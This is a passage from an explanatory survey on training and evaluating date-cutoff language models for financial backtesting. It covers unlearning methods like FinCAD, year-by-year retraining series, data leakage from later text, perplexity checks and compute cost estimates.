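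A financial test of divergence decoding used 41 large American mergers and acquisitions that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had memorised, out of 294 from 2010 to 2024. The researchers split the 41 deals into two sets and tried to remove the model's knowledge of one while keeping its knowledge of the other. The prompt placed the model at the end of the year before each deal and asked which companies the buyer might consider. Divergence decoding significantly reduced how often Gemma named the real target. Gemma's score on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 77.9 to 77.6 with the formula above, and to 75.1 with a variant that blocks the tokens on which the small models differ most.

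This is good evidence that the method can suppress outcomes the tester has listed. The experiment doesn't test a date cutoff, because Merchant and Levy sorted the deals by date and assigned them alternately to a set to forget and a set to keep, so both sets covered the same years.

They also left out deals that the smaller Gemma model had already learned. Both small models start from that model, so both would contain that knowledge, and subtracting one from the other would largely cancel what they were trying to measure. A full date cutoff would have this problem with every event the small model learned in pretraining. Using a small point-in-time model as $q$ could avoid this, but it would still require training a model from scratch for each cutoff, though a much smaller one.

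The method is also sensitive to instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to answer requests in a particular style. If the large model is likely to write a company's name after "1." but one of the small models is likely to write a ticker symbol, the difference between the small models' logits reflects formatting as well as knowledge. To reduce this problem, Merchant and Levy had to train the small models on questions and answers written by the large one.

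Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, avoid the small models with a method called FinCAD, which runs the same model on two prompts. One contains the financial data available at the time. The other leaves out the data and encourages the model to recall what happened to the share. FinCAD then subtracts the second set of logits from the first:

$$\text{adjusted logits} = (1+\alpha)\,l_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,l_{\text{memory}}.$$

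FinCAD's memory prompt is the wording that, in a search, made each model best at recalling whether a share had risen or fallen over the following quarter, given only the company and the date. FinCAD also raises $\alpha$ when a model's confidence about a company changes a lot from date to date and is unusually high for the date in question, since this suggests memory of a particular event. Steady confidence is more likely to reflect a general opinion of the company, so FinCAD subtracts less.

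Li and colleagues used five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to trade the shares of five large technology companies from 2010 to 2020. The table shows what $100,000 became with Qwen2.5-14B trading, compared with buying and holding each share.

| Company | Buy and hold | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B with FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1,379,000 | $1,089,000 | $237,000 |
| Microsoft | $654,000 | $652,000 | $255,000 |
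| Apple | $1,106,000 | $982,000 | $806,000 |
| Netflix | $4,075,000 | $2,572,000 | $1,491,000 |
| Amazon | $1,355,000 | $1,237,000 | $889,000 |

FinCAD reduced the final value by 45 per cent on average. For 2025, which was after the model's cutoff, it left three of the five results unchanged and slightly raised the other two, so the correction mostly affected the years covered by the model's training data.

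The size of the correction is harder to defend. Even without FinCAD, Qwen2.5-14B did not beat buying and holding on any of the five shares. Memory may still have helped it by making it more likely to hold companies that later did well. But a model with no memory could also have bought Nvidia and kept it, so $237,000 may be too low an estimate of what such a model would have earned. FinCAD can also damage reasoning. With a fixed correction, one of the five models, DeepSeek-7B, lost 21 percentage points on a test of school mathematics.

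Li and colleagues also checked whether FinCAD made old results a better guide to new ones. They ranked eleven models by risk-adjusted return on an S&P 500 fund from 2010 to 2020 and compared the ranking with that for 2025. The average rank correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with FinCAD, but fell to 0.55 when they hid the names and to 0.48 when they used a stronger instruction to ignore later events. The test is sensible because the models could not have memorised the 2025 results. But it covers one fund, one later year and one run of each model, and the improvement disappears without Qwen2.5-14B. Li and colleagues describe FinCAD as a partial remedy and say that no ground truth exists for how much of a return came from memory.

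### What "impossible" means here

No general theorem shows that removing knowledge of a period from a trained model is impossible. The nearest result, in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025), concerns models trained in stages and methods that use only the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent.

One analysis considers two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, which leaves them with slightly different parameters. Gradient ascent on the same forget set then widens the difference. In the simplest case, with a single parameter, each step multiplies the difference by a fixed factor greater than 1. If the factor is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to 1.17 after 50 steps. The two models can't both end up close to the same retrained model, so a method that ignores the order of training can't work for both.

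The proof covers only linear models, but Yu and colleagues saw the same divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The effect of unlearning on the models' mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on when in training they had learned the material to be forgotten. Forgetting was usually slowest when they had learned it last. Knowledge from after a cutoff date may therefore be especially slow to remove if developers add their newest text late in training. The theorem does not rule out methods that also use the retain set, plan for deletion during training, or come with formal guarantees under stronger assumptions.

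What is missing is a demonstration. No method has yet produced a full date cutoff on a leading model, and proving that one had worked would be circular. Ye's measure of success makes the problem explicit. Let $L$ be a model's error on the deleted period. The share of the necessary change that an unlearning method achieves is

$$\kappa = \frac{L_{\text{unlearned}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{retrained}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

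If the original model's error is 0.40, the retrained model's is 0.60 and the unlearned model's is 0.55, then $\kappa$ is 0.75, meaning that unlearning raised the error by three quarters as much as retraining did. The tester needs the retrained model to know whether the rise of 0.15 is too little, too much or exactly right, but a tester who has that model doesn't need the unlearned one.

Checking for leftover memory may not show whether knowledge of a year has been deleted. When Ye's models had memorised little about a year, those trained with and without that year's data behaved almost identically. Finding no trace of the year could therefore mean that the deletion had worked or that the test could not have detected a failure.

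A tester could try to validate a method on small models, where retraining is practical, and then trust it on a large one. The DatedGPT series would allow this for language models. A tester could unlearn everything after 2020 from the model with a 2024 cutoff and compare its forecasts with those of the model with a 2020 cutoff. But Ye's results suggest that success might not carry over. Only one of twelve combinations of model and unlearning method stayed close to the retrained model in all four training periods, with $\kappa$ between 0.74 and 1.18. It did so because a threshold that Ye had fixed in advance happened to fall between the original and retrained models' errors. The same method overshot the retrained model on one of the other two types of model and fell short of it on the other.

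## Training a separate model for each cutoff year

A model trained without any data about 2016 has nothing about that year to unlearn. In rolling-cutoff retraining, a developer trains one point-in-time model per period, and the tester uses each model to forecast the period after its cutoff, as with the random forest. Developers have built these series of models in three ways, which differ in how much training they reuse from one year to the next.

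### Starting again for each year

The most direct way is to start from random parameters every time. If $D_{\le y}$ is the text available by the end of year $y$, the model for that year is

$$\theta_y = \text{train}(\theta_{\text{random}},\, D_{\le y}).$$

Time Machine GPT, from 2024, was an early series trained this way. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes it as twelve English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, each the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Its developers trained the models on news and on Wikipedia articles as they stood at the time, reconstructed from old revisions.

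The twelve models in *DatedGPT* are larger, with 1.3 billion parameters each. The team used the year of each page in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, to make twelve training sets. They trained each model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, with the same design and settings.

Because every model gets the same amount of training, a difference between the 2015 and 2020 models mostly reflects the text they were trained on. However, most of what a small model learns from 100 billion tokens is ordinary English and general knowledge, which hardly change from year to year, so this method wastes compute by teaching them twelve times.

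### One training run in date order

A developer can instead sort the text by date, train on it once from oldest to newest, and save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, at the end of each year. Each model then continues from the previous one and reads only the new year's text, $D_y$:

$$\theta_y = \text{train}(\theta_{y-1},\, D_y).$$

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model PIT-4B on one trillion tokens from FineWeb, the larger collection that FineWeb-Edu is drawn from. They saved a checkpoint for each December from 2013 to 2024.

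ChronoGPT, the series that Arunkumar and colleagues used in their Federal Reserve tests, was also trained in date order. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, along with a companion series, ChronoBERT, whose models fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. They first trained a base model of each kind on text from before 2000. They had only 7 billion tokens of it, so they trained ChronoBERT on the same text more than sixty times and ChronoGPT about three times. They then continued training on another 65 billion tokens of text from 2000 onwards, one year at a time, which gave 26 checkpoints in each series.

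He and colleagues compared their models with StoriesLM, an older family of models trained on historical newspapers. Kocur describes StoriesLM's training text as an expanding sequence. This suggests training in date order, but it could also mean that the developer started again each year on a growing collection.

Training in date order makes the years harder to compare, because a later checkpoint has had more training as well as newer text. If PIT-4B's trillion tokens were spread evenly over twelve years, the 2013 checkpoint would have been trained on about 83 billion of them. The checkpoints also differ in learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training, which improves the finished model. Kelly and colleagues lowered it steadily over the second half of the run, so they saved the earliest checkpoints before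 this improvement had begun. A tester who finds that forecasts get better from 2014 to 2024 can't tell whether the later years were easier to predict or the later checkpoints were better models.

### Separate experts for separate periods

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained on each document only once and still kept the years apart. They divided 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into six two-year periods, from 2013–14 to 2023–24, and trained a separate model, or expert, with 480 million parameters on each. When someone asks about a particular year, the system switches off the experts for later periods and mixes the predictions of the rest. If $P_k(x)$ is the probability that expert $k$ gives to the next token $x$, the mixture gives it

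$$P(x) = \sum_{k\ \text{allowed}} w_k\,P_k(x),$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Suppose the experts for 2013–14, 2015–16 and 2017–18 give "Brexit" probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.10 as the next word. With equal weights, the mixture gives it 0.04.

How useful this is for a backtest depends on which experts stay on. According to the abstract of *TiMoE*, the system masks every expert whose training period ends after the date of the question. The method described in the body of the paper is looser, and leaves on the expert whose period includes the question's year. For a forecast as of March 2019, that would be the expert for 2019–20, which was trained on pages from the first year of the pandemic.

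This is reasonable for a question about who held an office in 2019, but a forecaster needs the stricter rule. Under that rule, a forecast made in December 2020 could draw only on text up to the end of 2018. Shorter periods would keep the experts more up to date but leave less text to train each one, and the expert for 2013–14 already had only 8.7 billion tokens.

Faro and colleagues also tried a router, a small network that chooses the weights for each input. They trained one version alone and another together with the expert for each document's own period. All the years share the router, so a question dated 2016 may get weights that depend partly on text from 2024. A network this small can't store many facts, but there is little reason to accept even a small leak, because the router adds little accuracy. On eight general tests, both versions averaged 49.6 per cent, compared with 49.3 for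 equal weights.

A single model trained on all 100 billion tokens averaged 52.5 per cent on those tests. Faro and colleagues consider the gap a manageable trade-off for time-awareness, but they measured it with all six experts active. Under the strict rule, a forecast as of January 2015 would use one expert, and the six experts averaged 47.8 per cent when tested individually.

They also wrote 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that change, whose wrong options had been true earlier, became true later or were never relevant. The versions with a router were about 3 per cent more accurate than ordinary models with around 3 billion parameters. The abstract reports up to 15 per cent fewer errors from future knowledge, but the detailed results show that the system mainly avoids outdated and irrelevant answers. Avoiding outdated answers is useful in a chatbot but does not prevent lookahead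 bias.

| Series | Method | Parameters | Cutoffs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | From scratch each year | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | About 100 billion tokens per model |
| PIT-4B | One run in date order | 4 billion | 2013–2024 | 1 trillion tokens by the last checkpoint |
| ChronoBERT | Base model, then one year at a time | 149 million | 1999–2024 | 460 billion tokens by 1999, counting repeats, and 525 billion by 2024 |
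| TiMoE | One expert per two-year period | 480 million per expert | 2014–2024 | 8.7 to 24.8 billion tokens per expert |

### What the date on a document means

All these methods rely on the dates attached to the documents. For web pages, the available date is usually the day a crawler copied the page. The text can't have been written after that day, but it may be much older. *DatedGPT* points out that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s.

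Kelly and colleagues describe FineWeb as indexed by publication timestamp, which is probably a mistake in wording. FineWeb consists of pages from Common Crawl's archives, and both *DatedGPT* and Faro and colleagues identify the dates in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, as crawl dates.

If so, the mistake doesn't weaken PIT-4B's cutoff, because a crawl date is safer than a publication date. For example, El Lahib and colleagues found a database of North Korean missile launches that would go into the 2017 training set by publication date, even though it includes launches from 2023. Sorting by crawl date puts that version of the page in 2023 or later, which keeps it out of the earlier models' training data.

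When a model's cutoff is based on crawl dates, the model may know less about its final year than the cutoff suggests. A crawl from 2020 contains pages from many earlier years, and Faro and colleagues warn that recent knowledge can end up underrepresented. Cheng and colleagues found that RedPajama's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was years earlier than its newest data. A forecaster in January 2021 would have followed the news of 2020 closely, but a model trained on the 2020 crawl may have seen relatively little of it. Its forecasts would then be free of leakage but worse than the evidence available at the time allowed.

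Sorting by crawl date also puts old pages in the wrong order. In a training run like PIT-4B's, an article written in 2005 may come after one written in 2015 if it was crawled later.

### Later facts in instruction data

A base model only continues text, so developers usually add instruction tuning to make it answer questions. The public datasets for this are recent, and much of their content comes from modern language models. Instruction tuning can therefore introduce facts from after the cutoff, even if the developer dated the pretraining text carefully.

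One approach is to filter a modern dataset. For ChronoGPT, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* used GPT-4.1 to flag any conversation that referred to something that appeared or became important only after 1999. The paper kept about 425,000 examples that GPT-4.1 passed with the highest confidence score. It used the same examples for every cutoff, which is safe for all of them. But a 2024 model tuned on pre-2000 material may lose some of the language of its own period, and the paper suggests that this may have made its models from different years perform more alike.

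Kelly and colleagues used a weaker filter, in which they had GPT-5-nano remove examples containing facts that could become outdated. About 89 per cent of the examples remained. Their prompt lists "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as acceptable because the statement will always be true. An instruction-tuned model with a 2013 cutoff could therefore learn about React 18, a web-programming tool released in 2022. The base checkpoints are safer for a strict test, although software versions rarely help to predict share prices and the filter does remove news such as election results.

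*DatedGPT* instead creates new instruction data for each year, in a dataset called DatedInstruct. A small modern model, Qwen3-4B, rates pages from that year's training text to select suitable ones. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turns each selected page into questions and answers. It may use only words from the page and a fixed list of function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions. A script discards any question-answer pair that contains other words, leaving about 60,000 pairs per year.

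The rule keeps out names and terms that did not yet exist, so no answer for 2018 can mention Covid-19. *DatedGPT* also concludes that the pairs contain no information beyond the page, but a check on words can't guarantee that. If a page from 2016 includes the sentence "Clinton is likely to defeat Trump", the modern model could write "Trump is likely to defeat Clinton" without using any new words. The modern models also select which pages to use and what to ask about them, and their training data shows which subjects later mattered. Errors like these are probably rare, since the model's task is to restate the page, but the script would not catch them.

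In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. They argue that a modern model's answers carry modern phrasing and attitudes even after later facts are filtered out. They built 1,000 answers from the words of old books, had Claude Opus write a matching question for each, and checked the results by hand. They then trained the 1913 model itself to write questions for other old passages, which gave 287,860 more pairs. A modern model still decided which pairs were good enough to keep.

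### Filters, tokenisers and designs from later years

Hindsight can also affect which old texts are used for training. He and colleagues kept only documents that scored well on the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a program from 2024 that rates how educational a text is. The pre-2000 documents used to train the 1999 model were therefore selected by 2024 standards. If the classifier gives higher scores to pages about the internet than to pages about fax machines, the 1999 model's training data will overrepresent the technology that later became dominant. Sarkar and Vafa describe a similar problem in a collection of financial news that covers only companies that survived. Nobody has measured how large the effect is in these series. A developer could avoid it by training a new filter on each period's text, though someone would still have to choose which kinds of text should score well.

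The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, can also leak information from after the cutoff. Developers build its vocabulary from a sample of text, giving common words their own tokens. A vocabulary built from text written in 2021 might include "Covid" as a single token, so a model trained on text from 2015 would have a token for a word that was not in its training data. The leak is weak, because the model would not have learned what the word meant. It is also easy to prevent by building the tokeniser from the historical text alone, as Luo and colleagues and Kocur both did.

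Nearly every design choice in these models dates from after their earliest cutoffs. The transformer, the kind of network they all use, dates from 2017, and PIT-4B's training uses an optimisation method from 2024. These choices give a model no information about events, but they affect what can be concluded from a backtest. If the 1999 ChronoGPT model forecasts the year 2000 well, the text of the time contained enough information for a good forecast. But nobody could have built the model in 1999, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have made that forecast then, or that an investor could have earned the profits in the backtest.

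Design choices can also depend on the test data. He and colleagues tried many mixes of sources for their corpus and kept the one that performed best, and they tracked progress on samples of recent web text. Validating only on data from before the test period, as in the random-forest example, would avoid this.

### How little old text there is

Testing a model on the 2008 financial crisis or the First World War requires a training cutoff from before large web archives existed. Such a model could use almost none of the 15 trillion tokens in the web dataset FineWeb. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98 per cent of it from books in Harvard's libraries. They mention Ranke-4B, a family of models from a group of economic historians, which has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 and had 80 billion tokens of training data.

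Other languages have far less text. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur downloaded Polish text from 1800 to 1918 from the Internet Archive until the search returned nothing new, then added a smaller library of transcribed literature. Together they came to 3.1 billion words, or 6.7 billion tokens.

The amount of text limits the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is that training uses computing power best at about 20 tokens per parameter. Kocur's collection therefore suits a model of about 340 million parameters, and the largest model in the series has 349 million. TypewriterLM would need about 145 billion tokens by this rule, so Luo and colleagues trained it on their 54 billion about 2.6 times, which helps less than new text would.

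The counts are also higher than the amount of usable text, because much of the text comes from scanned pages. Kocur tried to correct twenty short passages by hand and had to give up on nine. The software had mixed up columns or cut off sentences in these nine, and Kocur could not recover the original wording.

### How later text gets into old collections

Old books and newspapers were not crawled when they were published, so developers rely on library catalogues to date them. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could answer a question about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and that an earlier version contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both facts to multi-volume series that the catalogue dated by the year each series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives*, for example, began in 1789, so a volume that mentioned the Civil Rights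 Act passed a filter for text from before 1914.

Modern additions to old documents cause other leaks. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still wrote "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930, a larger model with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff, correctly answered who was US president in 1936. The Google notice would hardly affect a forecast, but the leak about the president would make a backtest of the 1932 election worthless.

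Kocur searched the Polish collection for leaks before training and removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5 per cent of the text. Some of these were duplicates, but 331 documents in the original collection contained the word "Hitler". Kocur could not use catalogue dates to identify one group of modern scans from a lending library.

Searching for later words and years also produces false alarms. "Stalin" appeared in the press of 1914 as an ordinary surname. An encyclopedia entry seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289, and a loan agreement from 1908 listed payments up to 1968. Kocur therefore checked suspicious terms by hand and, for weaker signs such as years, also checked whether the spelling was modern. Later text still made up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the collection, mostly because the literary library had filed recent translations under the dates of the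 original works. A later book that avoids modern words and dates could still pass every check.

### Checking the cutoff with perplexity

A developer can test the finished model as well as its training data. If the cutoff worked, perplexity should stay low on text from before the cutoff and rise on text from after it.

*DatedGPT* measured perplexity on news headlines about listed companies for each quarter from 2013 to 2024. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity began to rise steadily around 2020. The paper reports the same pattern for all twelve models, each at its own cutoff year.

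Perplexity per token depends on how a tokeniser splits the text, so Luo and colleagues used a measure that allows comparisons between models with different tokenisers:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}.$$

They applied it to short descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.60 on events after it. The historical models' scores began to rise close to their cutoffs, while the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary modern model, stayed roughly level across the centuries. Kocur ran a more controlled version, placing old and new words in matching sentences. The largest Polish model scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words from the period, and two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

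A rise in a model's score at the intended cutoff date shows that most of its training text ended there, but it can't rule out a small leak, because a few leaked documents barely affect an average over hundreds of events. Talkie-1930's score rose from 1.14 to 1.61, a larger increase than TypewriterLM's, even though Talkie-1930 could identify the president in office in 1936.

The turn can also be missing when nothing is wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues found no turn when they tested ChronoGPT on Federal Reserve documents, probably because the Fed's language had changed. The check therefore works best on text whose style changes little over time, such as short headlines.

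Asking about particular events can reveal leaks that an average hides. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* tested 26 yearly models by giving them the start of a sentence about each of six events, such as the 2016 Brexit referendum and the release of ChatGPT. The models completed 76 of 80 sentences correctly when the event came before their cutoff and none of 76 when it came after. This is good evidence against a large leak, but the test covers only six famous events, which a developer would probably notice while cleaning the data.

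A correct answer about an event after the cutoff doesn't always mean that later data leaked into training. When He and colleagues asked a ChronoBERT model with a 2020 cutoff who became president after the 2024 election, it answered Trump. They attribute this to the model's tendency to name a recent president.

Luo and colleagues asked about many more events, but their models recalled little of their training data. The version of TypewriterLM that did best at giving exact answers explained and dated only 6.2 per cent of 576 events from before its cutoff, and one of 1,168 later events. If it recalls leaked events as rarely as earlier ones, that one answer suggests that about sixteen later events were in its training data. The estimate is very rough, but it shows why a small model can pass this kind of test even when its training data contains leaks, and why a larger model trained on the same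 text might reveal more of them.

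## What year-by-year retraining costs

Most point-in-time models have fewer than 5 billion parameters, and Talkie-1930, one of the largest, has 13 billion. Computing costs are much of the reason these models are small. For early cutoffs, a shortage of old text also limits their size, and a bigger budget can't fix that.

### From operations to dollars

The computation needed to train a language model depends mainly on its number of parameters, $N$, and the number of tokens it trains on, $D$. To predict one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes about

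$$6ND$$

operations. Merchant and Levy use the same rule, and count two operations per parameter for each token that a finished model processes.

Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, so the rule gives

$$6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{9}) \times (10^{11}) = 7.8 \times 10^{20}.$$

*DatedGPT* reports about 2,000 hours on A100s, Nvidia chips from 2020, for "each round of pretraining". An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format usually used for training, or $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ in 2,000 hours. A "round" must mean one model, because training all twelve in that time would have required four times the chips' top speed. Training one required about 35 per cent of top speed, which is normal.

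Twelve models need about 24,000 hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to money with the formula

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{top speed per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour},$$

where utilisation is the share of the top speed that the chips achieve. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a variant of the A100's successor, the H100. At that price, the twelve DatedGPT models would cost $36,000 to $72,000. Older chips usually rent for less, so the real figure may be lower.

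Like the other whole-series totals here, this one is a rough estimate made by multiplying published hours by published prices, not a figure any developer has quoted. It covers chip rental for successful runs but not salaries, data preparation or failed experiments.

### One run or twelve

Suppose a developer wants a 4-billion-parameter model for each year from 2013 to 2024, and has a trillion tokens of text spread evenly over those years. One run in date order, with a checkpoint saved each December, takes $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If the developer starts again every year on all the text so far, the first run uses a twelfth of the text, the second two twelfths, and so on. The total is

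$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 12}{12} = 6.5$$

times as much computation. Giving every model a full trillion tokens takes 12 times as much.

PIT-4B is an example of the single-run design. Kelly and colleagues report that each chip processed about 10,000 tokens a second, so the run took roughly 28,000 chip-hours on H100s and the related GH200s. The table uses Denain and Wu's range of prices and assumes the same speed for the other two designs.

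| Design | Operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run in date order | $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 28,000 | $42,000–84,000 |
| Twelve runs on growing text | $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 182,000 | $270,000–550,000 |
| Twelve runs of a trillion tokens | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 336,000 | $500,000–1,000,000 |

The single run saves compute because each year's model reuses all the earlier training, but its early checkpoints have had much less training than its later ones.

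Twelve separate runs, each on more text than the last, don't solve this, because the 2013 model still gets only a twelfth of the text. The extra money buys a complete learning-rate schedule for every model. A developer could get that more cheaply by copying each checkpoint from a single run and lowering the learning rate only on the copy, using text from before that checkpoint's cutoff. If each copy needed 20 billion tokens, all twelve would add 24 per cent to the cost of the single run.

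Only the most expensive design gives each year's model the same amount of training. DatedGPT uses this design on a smaller scale, but its models' scores still differ slightly. On seven general tests, the instruction-tuned model with a 2013 cutoff averaged 39.4 and the one with a 2024 cutoff averaged 41.8. The reason may be that later web pages are better training material, or that some of them discuss the tests.

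### Larger models

Testers usually want to know about much bigger models than these. According to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2024), Meta needed about 1.7 million A100 hours to train Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Training twelve versions would take about 20 million A100 hours.

For leading models, the best figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI development, estimates that xAI used 246 million H100 hours to train Grok 4, its 2025 model, at a cost of $490 million. Twelve versions at that price would cost $5.9 billion. The table applies Denain and Wu's wider price range to every model, treating an A100 hour as if it cost as much as an H100 hour.

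| Model | Chip-hours for one version | Chip-hours for twelve | Rental cost of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 2,000 | 24,000 | $36,000–72,000 |
| PIT-4B | 28,000 | 336,000 | $0.5–1.0 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.7 million | 20 million | $31–61 million |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | 3.0 billion | $4.4–8.9 billion |

The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague. A separate Epoch AI summary puts the run at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If both figures are right, the chips ran at 57 per cent of their top speed, whereas Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on H800s. At 35 per cent, the same run would take about 400 million chip-hours and cost $800 million at $2 an hour, so twelve versions would cost nearly $10 billion.

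An estimate for GPT-4.5 is in the same range. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, figures that multiply out to between 86 million and 396 million H100-hours.

Grok 4 is still the largest training run Epoch AI lists, but today's leading models may well have cost more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. If that trend held for the 16 months after Grok 4's release in July 2025, a leading model would now cost about $2.6 billion to train, and twelve such models would cost $31 billion. The trend describes a group of models over several years, so an estimate based on it could be far from the actual cost of any one model.

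Merchant and Levy say that training a leading model just for backtests is probably too expensive. It clearly is for a university or an investment fund, but the largest developers could pay for it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Twelve models at the original Grok 4 estimate would cost about 60 per cent of that. The company would have to take the computing power from its customers or its next model.

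A good model below the top tier would cost far less. Denain and Wu estimate that the Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million in a year on computing for research and development, and that 22.6 per cent of this went on final training runs for the models it released. That is about $32 million for all the year's models, including a video generator. Training twelve versions of each would cost about $380 million, so twelve versions of one language model would cost less.

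An outside team should expect to pay for more than the final runs. By the same estimates, final runs made up 10 to 23 per cent of research computing at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. The rest went on things such as experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A newcomer has to work out a training recipe before the final runs, while a developer that already has one can reuse it with older text.

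### Post-training, testing and renewal

Post-training adds almost nothing to the cost of a small series. Each DatedGPT model made three training passes over about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. If a pair averages 500 tokens, that is 90 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the pretraining text.

Leading models need much more, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on this for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI's estimate covers all of Grok 4's training, so the total for twelve versions should already include it. Each operation also costs more at this stage, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5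 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in their main text, and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix.

Testing the models takes much less computation than training them. Suppose a tester gives each of twelve 4-billion-parameter models 784 questions, the number needed in an earlier example to detect a difference of 0.01 in Brier score. If each question takes 100,000 tokens of search results and reasoning, and the tester repeats everything ten times, the models process 9.4 billion tokens. Testing uses two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training, so the total is 0.3 per cent of the computation for a single trillion-token training run. Even if the chips ran at a tenth of their training efficiency, testing would take 3 per cent of the chip time of that run.

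Merchant and Levy's divergence decoding uses two small models to adjust a large model's output, which avoids retraining the large model but requires more computation for each token. With a 27-billion-parameter model and two 4-billion-parameter models, the increase is about 30 per cent.

A series also needs a new model every year. With separate runs, each new model requires another full run. With a date-ordered run like PIT-4B's, training on another 83 billion tokens would take about 2,300 chip-hours, or $3,500 to $7,000. Testers who want their results to apply to the newest kind of model will pay more, because they also need to train a model of that kind for every earlier year.

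Falling prices reduce the cost of retraining only if the models stay the same size. Epoch AI reports that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the cost of training twelve models of Grok 4's size would drop from $5.9 billion to about $800 million in five years, but Grok 4 would by then be a very old design.

### Updating a model instead of replacing it

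A developer can add a year to a finished model through continual pretraining, which means continuing its pretraining on new text. The main risk is that the model forgets what it learned from the old text. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a method that kept this forgetting close to negligible in models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters. The developer raises the learning rate again for the update and mixes in a little of the original text, a practice called replay. Replay is safe for a point-in-time series because the repeated text is older than the cutoff.

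In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested a much longer series of updates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from a May 2013 web crawl, then updated it on each of 113 later crawls, up to July 2024. In one of their best versions, half the text in each update was new and half came from earlier crawls, and the peak learning rate fell from one update to the next. The whole series used 440 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch with cutoffs roughly two years apart, which took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many.

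They measured the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better, on web pages they kept out of training. On pages from before each model's cutoff, the two series were within 0.001 of each other. The updated series was 0.021 lower on pages from the latest month it had trained on, and 0.009 lower on later pages.

This comparison favours updating in two ways. A retrained model could be almost two years out of date when tested, whereas the updated one was always current. Li and colleagues also gave the updated series twice the token budget on which they based the retrained models. When they halved it to match, the updated series did worse on older pages by 0.028, or about 3 per cent higher perplexity. The retrained models also kept a small lead on 22 general tests, averaging 50.6 per cent against 49.3.

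The saving is much larger than 2.6-fold for someone who wants many cutoffs. Retraining from scratch for all 114 crawls would take about 19 trillion tokens at the seven models' token budgets, or 43 times as many as the updated series. The monthly checkpoints would also suit strict backtests. Li and colleagues left out a common quality filter because its developers had trained it on pages from every month, and they chose their settings using only the first ten months.

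Updating a released model can be cheaper still. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by training them on web pages crawled after their cutoffs. They tested the models on questions written from daily news and scored the answers with F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that here gives each possible answer equal weight. The average score rose by 0.043 on events after the old cutoff and by 0.027 on earlier ones. Training on 6 billion tokens of high-quality text worked as well as training on 40 billion tokens of more mixed quality.

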